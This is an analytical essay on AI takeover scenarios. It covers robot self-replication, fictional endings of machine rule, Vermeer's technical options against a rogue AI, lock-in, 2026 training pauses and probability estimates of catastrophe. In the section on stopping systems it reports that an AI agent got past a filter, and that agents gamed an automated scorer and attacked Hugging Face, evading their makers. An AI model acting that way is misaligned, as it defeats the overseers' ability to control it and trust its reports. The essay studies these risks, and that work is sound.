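How long an AI would have to wait for its maintainers depends on how fast robots could multiply. Davidson and MacAskill call rapid multiplication an *industrial explosion*. In their account, a phase of AI-directed human labour is followed by autonomous replicators, which are robots and factories that can make more robots and factories without people. The last phase is atomically precise manufacturing, which is much the same as the nanotechnology in Gordon's story. They discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

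Davidson and MacAskill think the case for runaway growth is stronger for robot production than for software, even though software is much easier to copy. A likely reason is that improving AI takes new ideas, which may get harder to find, while a second robot factory can reuse the plans for the first. If robots can do every job involved, including the mining, then twice as many robots with twice as many factories can produce twice as much without any new discoveries.

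The doubling time is then roughly how long the whole system takes to produce its own equivalent. If a robot and its share of the mines, smelters, power stations and chip factories take a year to make another set, robot numbers double every year. To double every week, the system would have to reproduce as quickly as a fast-breeding organism, which is why the last phase matters so much.

Limited natural resources would stop weekly doubling fairly soon. If it began with 5 million robots weighing 100 kilograms each, after 52 weeks there would be about 2 × 10²² of them, with a combined mass more than a third of the Earth's. Long before that, they would run short of accessible metal or places to put factories. Growth this fast could therefore last months at most, though a few months would be enough to change who held power.

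More ordinary obstacles could slow the early phases. Mines take years to open, local people object to them, and factories have to wait for equipment such as transformers. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage, and could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. A government that can clear land by decree will open mines sooner. If authoritarian states do have this advantage, the first state to hand its heavy industry to machines may be one whose citizens have little say in the decision.

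### Counting to 100,675,000

Gordon gives one number that anyone can compare with the present, the 100,675,000 robots in the catalogue of 2200. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR, the industry's association, counts the industrial robots at work in factories each year. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock for 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9% in a year. If *N* is the stock in millions and *g* the growth rate, the stock reaches Gordon's total after this many years:

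ln(100.675 ÷ *N*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) = ln(100.675 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(1.09) ≈ 35

That is about 2060, some 140 years earlier than Gordon's date. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian news report, gives a more precise figure of nearly 5.08 million. Using it changes the answer by about two months, and the growth rate matters far more.

| Annual growth | Years from 2025 | Year reached |
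|---|---|---|
| 1.73% | 175 | 2200 |
| 5% | 62 | 2087 |
| 9% | 35 | 2060 |
| 15% | 21 | 2046 |

Gordon's date would be right if growth immediately fell to less than a fifth of its present rate and stayed there. The IFR sees no sign of such a slowdown and expects annual installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, helped by labour shortages and cheaper programming. But it doesn't forecast beyond 2029, and few industries grow at 9% for 35 years.

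If the number of robots doubled every year, as it would in a modest industrial explosion, the world would pass Gordon's total in a little over four years. If it doubled every week, that would take about a month. Gordon's robots have been copying themselves "for a long time" by 2200, yet annual doubling would turn a single robot into 100 million in 27 years. Something must have limited their growth, presumably owners who didn't want any more robots, but he never mentions it.

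A hundred million industrial robots would not amount to a robot empire, because they would still need people to maintain and repair them. IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice this is usually an arm, often bolted to the floor, that welds car doors or stacks boxes. Gordon's catalogue also covers sewer cleaners, delivery robots and tiny surgical machines, many of which IFR would count separately as service robots. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before.

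New industrial robots are concentrated in China, which installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States installed about 38,500. That ninefold gap is relevant to Davidson and MacAskill's point about industrial dominance, although most of what robot arms in China do still depends on the workers around them.

Humanoid robots are closer to what a self-sufficient economy would need, because they could in principle use the tools and stairs that people use. DCNews reports that, by the IFR's first count, companies sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many went to buyers who wanted them for generating AI training data rather than for doing a job. Carmakers testing them typically had fewer than ten. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, but sales don't measure what the robots can do unaided. It would be more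 useful to know how long a mine, a power station and a chip factory could keep supplying one another without human workers.

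## How machine rule might end

If robots ran their own mines and chip factories, people couldn't end their rule by going on strike. Gordon's scenario ends robot rule with a conspiracy. Other writers had imagined simpler endings long before him, some before computers existed. Each of their fictional endings relies on a mechanism, such as a ban or a breakdown, that might or might not work on machines that no longer need people.

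### A ban in time

Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 called for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has done almost that. A traveller crosses a remote mountain range and meets people who confiscate his watch and keep broken engines in a museum. Some four centuries earlier, their engineers had been well ahead of Europe's. Then a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would eventually supplant humanity. He feared how fast machines were changing rather than any machine that existed, and he wanted people to destroy the most advanced ones while they were still harmless.

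The argument led to a civil war that reportedly halved the population. The opponents of machines won, using every modern weapon they had and inventing several more. They then destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they chose after years of arguing over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, which they finally judged dangerous.

Butler was joking, but he saw why a ban is difficult. Somebody has to decide which machines to ban, and people who want to abolish dangerous machines can't easily give up their own while the other side is still armed. The winners also burned the engineering books, but by the time the traveller visited, scholars had rediscovered what most of the old machines were for. The ban survived because nobody wanted the machines back. Gordon's cyborgs would have to feel the same way about their robots for more than four centuries.

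Erewhon was also lucky to be hard to reach. The rest of the world went on making machines, as the traveller's watch shows, and at the end of the book he seeks investors to help him ship Erewhonians to Queensland as plantation labour.

A ban on advanced AI today could concentrate on advanced chips and the ASML machines that print them, leaving simpler machinery alone. That is much easier to police than all of engineering, at least while powerful AI needs those chips in large numbers. But the ban would have to cover every country able to build such systems, and each would have to believe that the others were complying. It would also have to come before machines are making the decisions, because after that people would no longer have the authority to impose it.

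### Breakdown

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), nearly everyone lives alone in a small underground room. A worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation by video. A Central Committee only announces changes that nobody seems to have chosen. The Machine has no mind, so it doesn't rule the way Gordon's robots do, but people don't make the important decisions either.

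The Machine's first faults are small. Strange gasps interrupt the music, the bathwater smells, and beds fail to appear when people call for them. People complain, then get used to each fault. Later they learn that the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, needs mending itself. Each engineer knows his own job, but nobody alive understands the whole Machine, and when it finally stops, the people underground die.

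Repair is a good choice of weak point for Forster's story, since it may be the last thing machines learn to do without human help. Gordon's robots avoid the ending of Forster's story because they repair themselves. A superintelligent system might also understand its own workings far better than Forster's engineers understood their machine. A breakdown therefore seems most likely early on, when machines have replaced the people who knew how to run things but can't yet do all the maintenance themselves.

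A breakdown of the machines would be a terrible way for people to regain control. A panel member quoted to the Millennium Project the Unabomber's manifesto, which says that turning off machines people depend on "would amount to suicide." A machine that turned itself off would have the same effect. Forster allows for some survivors, exiles who live on the surface, where the people below believe nobody can breathe. Anyone who hoped to outlive a breakdown would need food, water and practical skills from outside the system. Maintaining these takes money and effort every year, even while the machines work well, so most people probably wouldn't bother.

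### No heirs

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh. They can't reproduce, and a factory makes them from a secret recipe. As they take over the world's work, people stop having children. Helena, the wife of the factory's director, burns the recipe in the hope of putting things right, but by then robots all over the world have risen against people. The director thinks too late of a safeguard, making robots of different nationalities who would hate one another.

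The last people, besieged in the factory, plan to trade the recipe for their lives, but then learn that Helena has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The robots soon realise that they are wearing out and have killed everybody who could have made more. They order Alquist to rediscover the recipe, but he can't.

A modern AI is unlikely to lose the only copy of its own instructions, but much industrial knowledge isn't in any manual. An AI could have every document about making chips and still lack what thousands of technicians know from practice. If it killed the technicians before its robots had learned the work, it would face the same problem as Čapek's robots. RAND's study of extinction describes a similar danger for an AI that let its human maintainers die too soon.

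A patient machine would check whether it still needed people before killing them, as Sable does when it keeps people alive to run the power stations, so this ending suits hasty or angry machines. It also doesn't help people. The recipe could have protected them only while they still had it and the robots knew its value. But Čapek's play ends with two of the newer robots falling in love and Alquist sending them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve, though Čapek doesn't explain how they will have children.

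### Replacement

Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species. The Third Men breed enormous brains and house them in buildings. These Great Brains, which Stapledon counts as the Fourth Men, come to rule their makers and use them as experimental subjects. They are living tissue rather than machinery, but their position is close to that of a superintelligent computer, since they know a vast amount and can't move.

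The Great Brains eventually reach the limits of what they can understand. They conclude that a mind needs a body and emotions as well as intellect, so they design a new human species, the Fifth Men, to have all three. Their period ends because they decide that something else would be better than they are, not because anyone outwits them.

Machine rulers would hand power to better minds only if they cared more about some other goal than about their own position. Stapledon's Brains want to understand the universe, and better minds would help with that. Other machines might accept only successors that share their goals, as Sable does, and then little would change for anyone else.

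Replacement could also happen without any ruler choosing it. Hanson expects his age of copied workers to last only a year or two before something else follows. Machine rule might then be a series of short periods, each ended by faster machines. People would regain control only if one set of successors were human or chose to give power back. Stapledon's ending is the gentlest of the old ones, but in it people can only hope that their rulers choose good successors.

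### Taking power back

Gordon's commandos conspire against the robots rather than wait for them to fail or resign. One panel member responded to the draft by asking whether "evolvable robots more capable and intelligent than humans" would "fall for this". In the version the Millennium Project published, the commandos ask themselves almost the same question. They answer by listing useful qualities in a conspirator, such as randomness and secrecy, but don't offer a plan.

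Randomness is the most interesting item on Gordon's list, because it can protect a weaker player from a cleverer one. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses the coin instead of choosing a side will win half the time against any opponent, since there is no pattern to detect. But tossing only stops the opponent from doing better than chance, and if the commandos needed to win ten such games in a row, they would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A cleverer opponent would also try to avoid games this fair.

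Secrecy is harder to defend. Suppose each conspirator has one chance in ten thousand per year of giving the plan away, which would make them extraordinarily discreet. The probability that nobody does so in 75 years is:

| Conspirators at any time | Chance that the secret lasts 75 years |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

A hundred people might just manage to end machine rule, but they would have to disable machines all over the world, including tiny ones that work as spies.

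The panel member who complained of an "idiot plot" may have accidentally suggested a better method. This reader suspected that a network of machines would find it confusing to reconcile competing versions of reality, which people do with little difficulty. If so, someone could feed the network a false belief and let it spread. OpenAI's agents did something like this to themselves when hundreds of them worked to fool a scorer that didn't exist, so intelligent machines can still be wrong. But robots that share everything would also tell each other that somebody had deceived them, and the commandos have to keep the deception going for three generations.

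A more believable revolt would have robots on both sides. Some might help people out of pity, or to get resources that other robots were using. Human rebels have often won because part of the ruling side deserted. Gordon says that his commandos studied the machines' emotional weaknesses, but he doesn't say whether they ever found a robot willing to listen.

### What an end to copying would do

Suppose, generously, that the commandos stop every robot from copying itself on the first day of their 75 years. The robots then have no new recruits and can only wear out. If each has the same chance of failing in any year, and *L* is the average working life in years, the share still working after *t* years is:

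share left = e^(−*t*/*L*)

For a 20-year average life, that gives e^(−75/20) ≈ 0.02. For a 200-year life it gives e^(−75/200) ≈ 0.69.

| Average working life | Left after 75 years | Time until 1% are left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | about 2% | 92 years |
| 50 years | about 22% | 230 years |
| 200 years | about 69% | 921 years |

If robots last about as long as a good factory machine, the plan nearly works. If they last ten times longer, most will still be there when the conspirators' great-grandchildren expect to have won. Even if only 2% of the hundred million robots in Gordon's catalogue of 2200 survived, two million machines would remain, and the population may well have grown since then.

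Gordon's robots had also been repairing themselves since before 2200. A robot that replaces each part as it fails has no fixed working life, so it belongs at the bottom of the table or below it. This fits the published story, in which the end of copying only "began to stabilize the robot population." With no births and very few deaths, a population stays about the same size. Gordon reasonably adds that "from there it was tricky".

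The commandos would therefore need to stop robots from repairing themselves as well as from copying themselves, because a robot that can make a complete set of its own spare parts can assemble them into another robot. To prevent copying, somebody has to control the factories that make the parts. Those factories presumably also supply the machines that run farms and power stations, so a shortage of parts would hurt people too.

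A partial success might not last long either. If 2% of the robots survived, recovered the ability to copy themselves, and doubled in number every year, they would be back to full strength in about five and a half years, undoing 75 years of waiting. To prevent this, the commandos would have to take control of the surviving robots or persuade them not to start copying themselves again. Gordon doesn't explain how they managed it.

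### Emergency measures against a rogue AI

Gordon's rebels have three generations to act and an enemy with physical bodies. A government facing hostile software that had already spread around the world would have neither advantage. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do in that case, acting alone and at short notice. He assumed a worst case in which the AI could survive without human maintainers and threatened people on a huge scale, and he examined three measures that might reach the whole world.

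The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Nobody knows how well this would work. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The area of strongest effect is also fairly small. In an extreme example, Vermeer supposes that each explosion covers 100,000 square kilometres and that the attacker needs to cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land:

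15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The pulses could wreck the power grids people need to survive and fight back, while the AI recovered from backups or still-working robots. The attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, and they might respond as if it were one. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt banking, public safety and much else, though it sounds milder. It might also be impossible, because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and no single organisation controls it. Many companies, a good number of them outside the United States, would have to cooperate at the same time. Even then, a capable AI might find other routes, since some of the targeted services exist mainly to make the network convenient for people. A successful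 shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

The last measure is to use other software against the rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. This second program would have an advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But it may be too slow if it has to wait for human permission, and may become a second rogue AI if it doesn't. Even an emergency off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find it first.

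Vermeer considers software the most promising of the three measures, although it is also the most speculative. In Glenn's "The Great Divides", a successful software hunter of this kind leads to artificial life that nobody can understand. A government might well accept that risk to avoid extinction, but the software would be a poor choice in a smaller emergency.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, even if a government is willing to do great damage. Countries would do better to agree on a joint response before any crisis, and better still to prevent one. His results apply mainly to last-resort measures, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, and non-technical ones, such as deterring the AI or bargaining with it. Local measures could work very well against a system that still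 needed its makers' computers.

A government would also have to know what it was fighting, as Gordon's rebels already do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded. If advisers mistook an AI's attack for a Chinese one, the United States might start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

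### Whether an order could last for ever

One of Gordon's readers on the Millennium Project's panel remarked that, whatever the technology, civilisation in his story behaves much as it did thousands of years ago, with empires rising and then falling. Gordon's narrator notes that the robots' empire, from its beginnings to its final defeat, lasted longer than Rome's or Britain's. But the reasons that human empires fell might not apply to machines.

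*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could lead to *lock-in*, in which a political order or set of values persists for a very long time because nothing can dislodge it. Human rulers die, and their heirs want different things. Officials become disloyal, and later generations reinterpret the founders' wishes. In the paper's view, AGI could remove each of these causes of change.

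They argue that a computer can keep an exact description of a set of goals and correct errors by comparing copies. It might even store the founders' minds as emulations, so that later administrators could ask them what they meant. The order also needs loyal workers. If one AI system is known to pursue the right goals, the order can make as many copies as it needs, none of which will age, check them against the original and reset any that have changed.

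A small calculation shows how powerful the comparison of copies is. Suppose the order keeps its founding values in several vaults, each with a 1% chance per year of corrupting its copy. Once a year it restores every vault to the majority version. With three vaults, the majority goes wrong only if at least two fail in the same year:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three vaults, at least two would fail together about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, a majority would be at least six, and that many would fail together about once in 2.3 billion years. Eight more vaults wouldn't be expensive for a world government.

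The order would still face outside enemies, so Finnveden and his co-authors assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They conclude that it could then pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will set one up, or that its goals would be good. It could preserve a democracy or a tyranny, with people or machines in charge.

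Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle to lock-in. Several powerful AI systems with different goals would have reason to undermine each other, and each would have to keep improving to avoid falling behind. Moravec imagines such a future in space, where minds constantly rewrite themselves to compete. But rivalry prevents lock-in only while it lasts, and rivals can make a deal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems settle their differences by designing a joint successor, which has no competitors.

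Values might also drift. Checking copies against an original works well for systems that never need to change, but an order that lasts a million years will meet situations its founders didn't imagine. Systems that are forbidden to learn may handle a new danger badly, but if they can learn, somebody has to judge which changes are improvements and which are disloyalty. Rosaleen Love's robots start from the same laws and drift far apart. Stored founders could settle some of these disputes, but a founder woken after a million years might be badly out of date, and one who spent years catching up would change somewhat in the process.

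Error is a separate problem, because majority voting protects only against independent failures. If all eleven vaults use software with the same fault, they can all produce the same wrong result at once, and the vote will not detect it. A mistake in the original description of the goals would also survive, because every check would confirm it. An order could reduce the danger by using systems of different designs, but these would be more likely to disagree.

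The claim about millions of years requires an institution with a very low risk of collapse. An order with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has even odds of ending within about 700 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly chance must stay below about one in 1.4 million. Error correction might keep the risk from random damage to stored files that low. It is much harder to show that the combined risk from war, bad judgement and unknown design faults would be that low, and nobody has the experience to estimate those risks.

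In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the very distant future. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it had been criticised on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. The weakness of the argument over billions of years may not matter much here, because an order that lasted only a thousand years would be enough to spoil Gordon's ending. It would have an even chance of lasting that long even if its yearly risk of ending were as high as one in 1,400.

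Lock-in would also help whoever won a revolt. Gordon's cyborgs have to prevent a new robot empire, and the Erewhonians have to keep their ban. Both would find this easier if incorruptible machines enforced the rules, but neither could safely use such machines.

### Stopping systems that still need their makers

All of these endings except Butler's come after people have lost control. In 2026, developers stopped some of their own systems while they still had control. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and queried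 an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

The pauses show that a company can halt a system running on its own computers, and that it will sometimes do so even when competitors are close behind. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes any stop impossible. OpenAI did not need to use force because it controlled the electricity, the chips and the decision to continue.

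Pausing a training run is weak evidence that people could stop a machine that resists being shut down, because it doesn't show what would happen if the system had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

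A kill switch also works only if its operators know when to use it. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the office of US congressman Ted Lieu complained that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI could have turned them off at any point. But according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Those agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a system trying to hide from its makers might have gone undetected for much longer.

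The pauses were also voluntary and easy to reverse, and OpenAI restarted its largest run once it was satisfied with its precautions. That is reasonable if the precautions work, but the company was deciding for itself both when to stop and when the danger had passed, with large sums of money depending on those decisions.

The AI systems of 2026 depend on their makers for power and hardware, but hospitals, banks and governments can come to depend on the systems. An off switch would still work then, but using it would hurt far more people. OpenAI could delay a training run and lose little except time, whereas a country that switched off the system running its power stations would have to find people who still knew how to run them.

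## How much a scenario can tell us

A scenario's writer has to connect the present to the ending through a series of events, whether robots end up in charge or people switch them off. Each added event makes the story easier to picture, which can make it more convincing, but it also makes the whole scenario less probable because that event might not happen.

### Why detail persuades

The prediction that people will one day revolt against robots is at least as likely to come true as the prediction that hereditary general-priests will one day lead such a revolt, because every revolt led by general-priests is also a revolt. In general, the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that either one happens. People who judge otherwise commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

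In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether adding an event to a scenario makes it seem more probable to professional forecasters, and they published the results the next year. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone, even though two events together can't be more probable than either one.

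Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Readers of a scenario also see only one version, because the writer doesn't print the bare ending beside it for comparison. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that showing each forecaster one version also rules out an innocent explanation, because forecasters who had never seen the longer version had no reason to read the shorter one as "a suspension but no invasion".

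The invasion raised the estimate because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely the suspension would be *after* an invasion, and that this higher figure raises their answer. Adding a motive has a similar effect. When students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation, they rated "killed one of his employees" as less likely, on average, than the same killing "to prevent him from talking to the police".

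Takeover stories are full of causes and motives, and they would be bad without them. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of Agent-2 helps explain why the American committee is in such a hurry. The theft makes the committee's decision easier to believe but the whole story less likely, because the spies might have failed.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When another group estimated how many men out of 100 fell into each category, only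 25% made the mistake. The error rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

People can avoid the fallacy by picturing a definite set of cases. A reader of Gordon's scenario could imagine a hundred possible histories of the next thousand years and ask how many contain a robot empire, then how many of those also contain the priests. The second number could not be larger than the first, although both would still be guesses.

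### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a story has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks like a safe bet, but the probability of the whole story is:

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

| Chance of each step | Seven steps | Eleven steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 9% |
| 90% | 48% | 31% |
| 95% | 70% | 57% |

Gordon's plot needs at least eleven assumptions, so even a reader who thinks each one is 90% likely should expect the story not to come true. One unlikely assumption can matter more than all the others. If a thousand conspirators have a 0.06% chance of keeping their secret for 75 years, a story that depends on the secret being kept can be at most 0.06% likely.

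This is the probability of the story, though, and not of its ending. Robots could lose power in many ways that involve no conspiracy. A story's probability is a minimum for its ending: if someone can defend a figure of 5% for one particular route to machine rule, machine rule must be at least 5% likely. Suppose there are eight independent routes, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

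1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Each of the eight stories may be improbable, but that is not a reason to dismiss what they have in common. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underrate equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. But they called it "highly misleading" to use scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

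### Carlsmith's six premises

A risk analyst can turn a story into an estimate by keeping only the steps that the conclusion needs. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that each premise would hold before 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.

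| Premise, in brief | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
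| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The 5% estimate is not very precise, but the method helps people see where they disagree. Someone who trusts developers to find a reliable way of training safe systems can lower the third figure, and one who trusts armies and governments to contain the damage can lower the fifth. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on one system dominating the world, as the more dramatic stories do.

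In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to produce such a shift. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five brings the result to about 12%, while subtracting ten points brings it below 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise about 2070 is 40% or 50% likely, so a serious reader could arrive at any figure in that range.

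Critics also object that this method tends to produce probabilities that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

Two features of the method push the estimate down, though one surprising outcome doesn't prove that the estimate was bad. First, people find it hard to assume that the earlier stages have already happened when they judge a later one. If Trump had already survived four stages at which most experts expected him to fail, that would have been strong evidence that the experts misunderstood the voters, and his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Second, people hesitate to assign any stage a probability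 as high as 98%, even when that is justified, and multiplying six probabilities that are each slightly too low gives a result that is much too low.

The number of stages is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, but lists separately the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding this claim to Carlsmith's list at 90% would lower the result from 5.1% to 4.6%. If his other figures already allowed for it, the analyst would wrongly be counting the same doubt twice.

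Carlsmith's figure is best read as a rough minimum for the risk of catastrophe from AI in general, because it covers only machines that seek power against people's wishes. It excludes cases where people use obedient machines to kill one another, or gradually lose their influence to machines with no goals of their own.

### How far the estimates differ

Researchers have been asking experts about machine takeover for half a century. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of 67 people working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered the question called the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

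*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

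The wording also produced something that looks very like the conjunction fallacy. As in Istanbul, the outcome seemed more likely when the question named a cause. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen.

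The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other. In 2023 it gathered a smaller group, half of them sceptical about AI risk and half concerned, for eight weeks, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
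| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Long-run effect of AI is extremely bad | 5% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned forecasters, 2023 | The same | 20% |

The concerned forecasters and the sceptics spent eight weeks reading the same material and answering each other's objections. At the end, the concerned group's figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The concerned group had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, so both had barely moved. Almost nobody in either group believed the number that averaging the two would give.

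The two groups were closer to agreement about the very long run. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future, which is close to asking when machines will rule. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Gordon's robots join their network in 2235, about halfway between. Many of the sceptics thought machines would eventually run things, but that this would take centuries and people would have time to prepare.

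A record of accuracy would help to choose between the groups, but it has helped little so far. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters had put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3% on average, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more badly. But accuracy on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about extinction, and the people who did best on those questions didn't hold noticeably different views about extinction from the others.

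### What experts expected in 1964

Theodore Gordon collected experts' opinions about thinking machines long before he wrote the robot empire scenario. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early Delphi study at RAND, and most of the dates it forecast have now passed. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects including automation, space and war, answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For each development, panel members estimated the year by which it had an even chance of happening.

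| Automation panel's forecast | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Largely true of airliners over land, but not of all aircraft |
| Automatic decisions are widespread in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers helped planners, but people kept the decisions |
| A machine understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No machine could take such a test in ordinary English until decades later |
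| A direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but don't make anyone cleverer |
| International agreements use the output of automation to guarantee everyone a minimum living standard | 2024 | 2018–2100 | No such agreements |

The panel also expected robot services to be widespread by 1990 at the latest, with robots collecting refuse, inspecting sewers and working as "household slaves". It was more accurate about direct links from shops to banks for checking customers' credit, which it expected in the 1970s and which began to appear then. The forecasts that failed mostly required a machine to understand something or a government to agree to something, whereas most of the successful ones extended things that computers could already do.

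Almost all members thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer added that the new economy would probably need only "the very ablest people" to manage it, and that earning a living might become a privilege. In 2000 American unemployment was about 4%, but the machines that were supposed to cause the problem hadn't arrived either, so the low rate doesn't show that the fear was foolish.

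Gordon and Helmer first asked their panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. The answers were so scattered that the researchers replaced the question with a more exact one, about when a machine would comprehend IQ tests and score high on them. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. The researchers then explained more carefully what "comprehends" meant and asked again. The median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984–2000.

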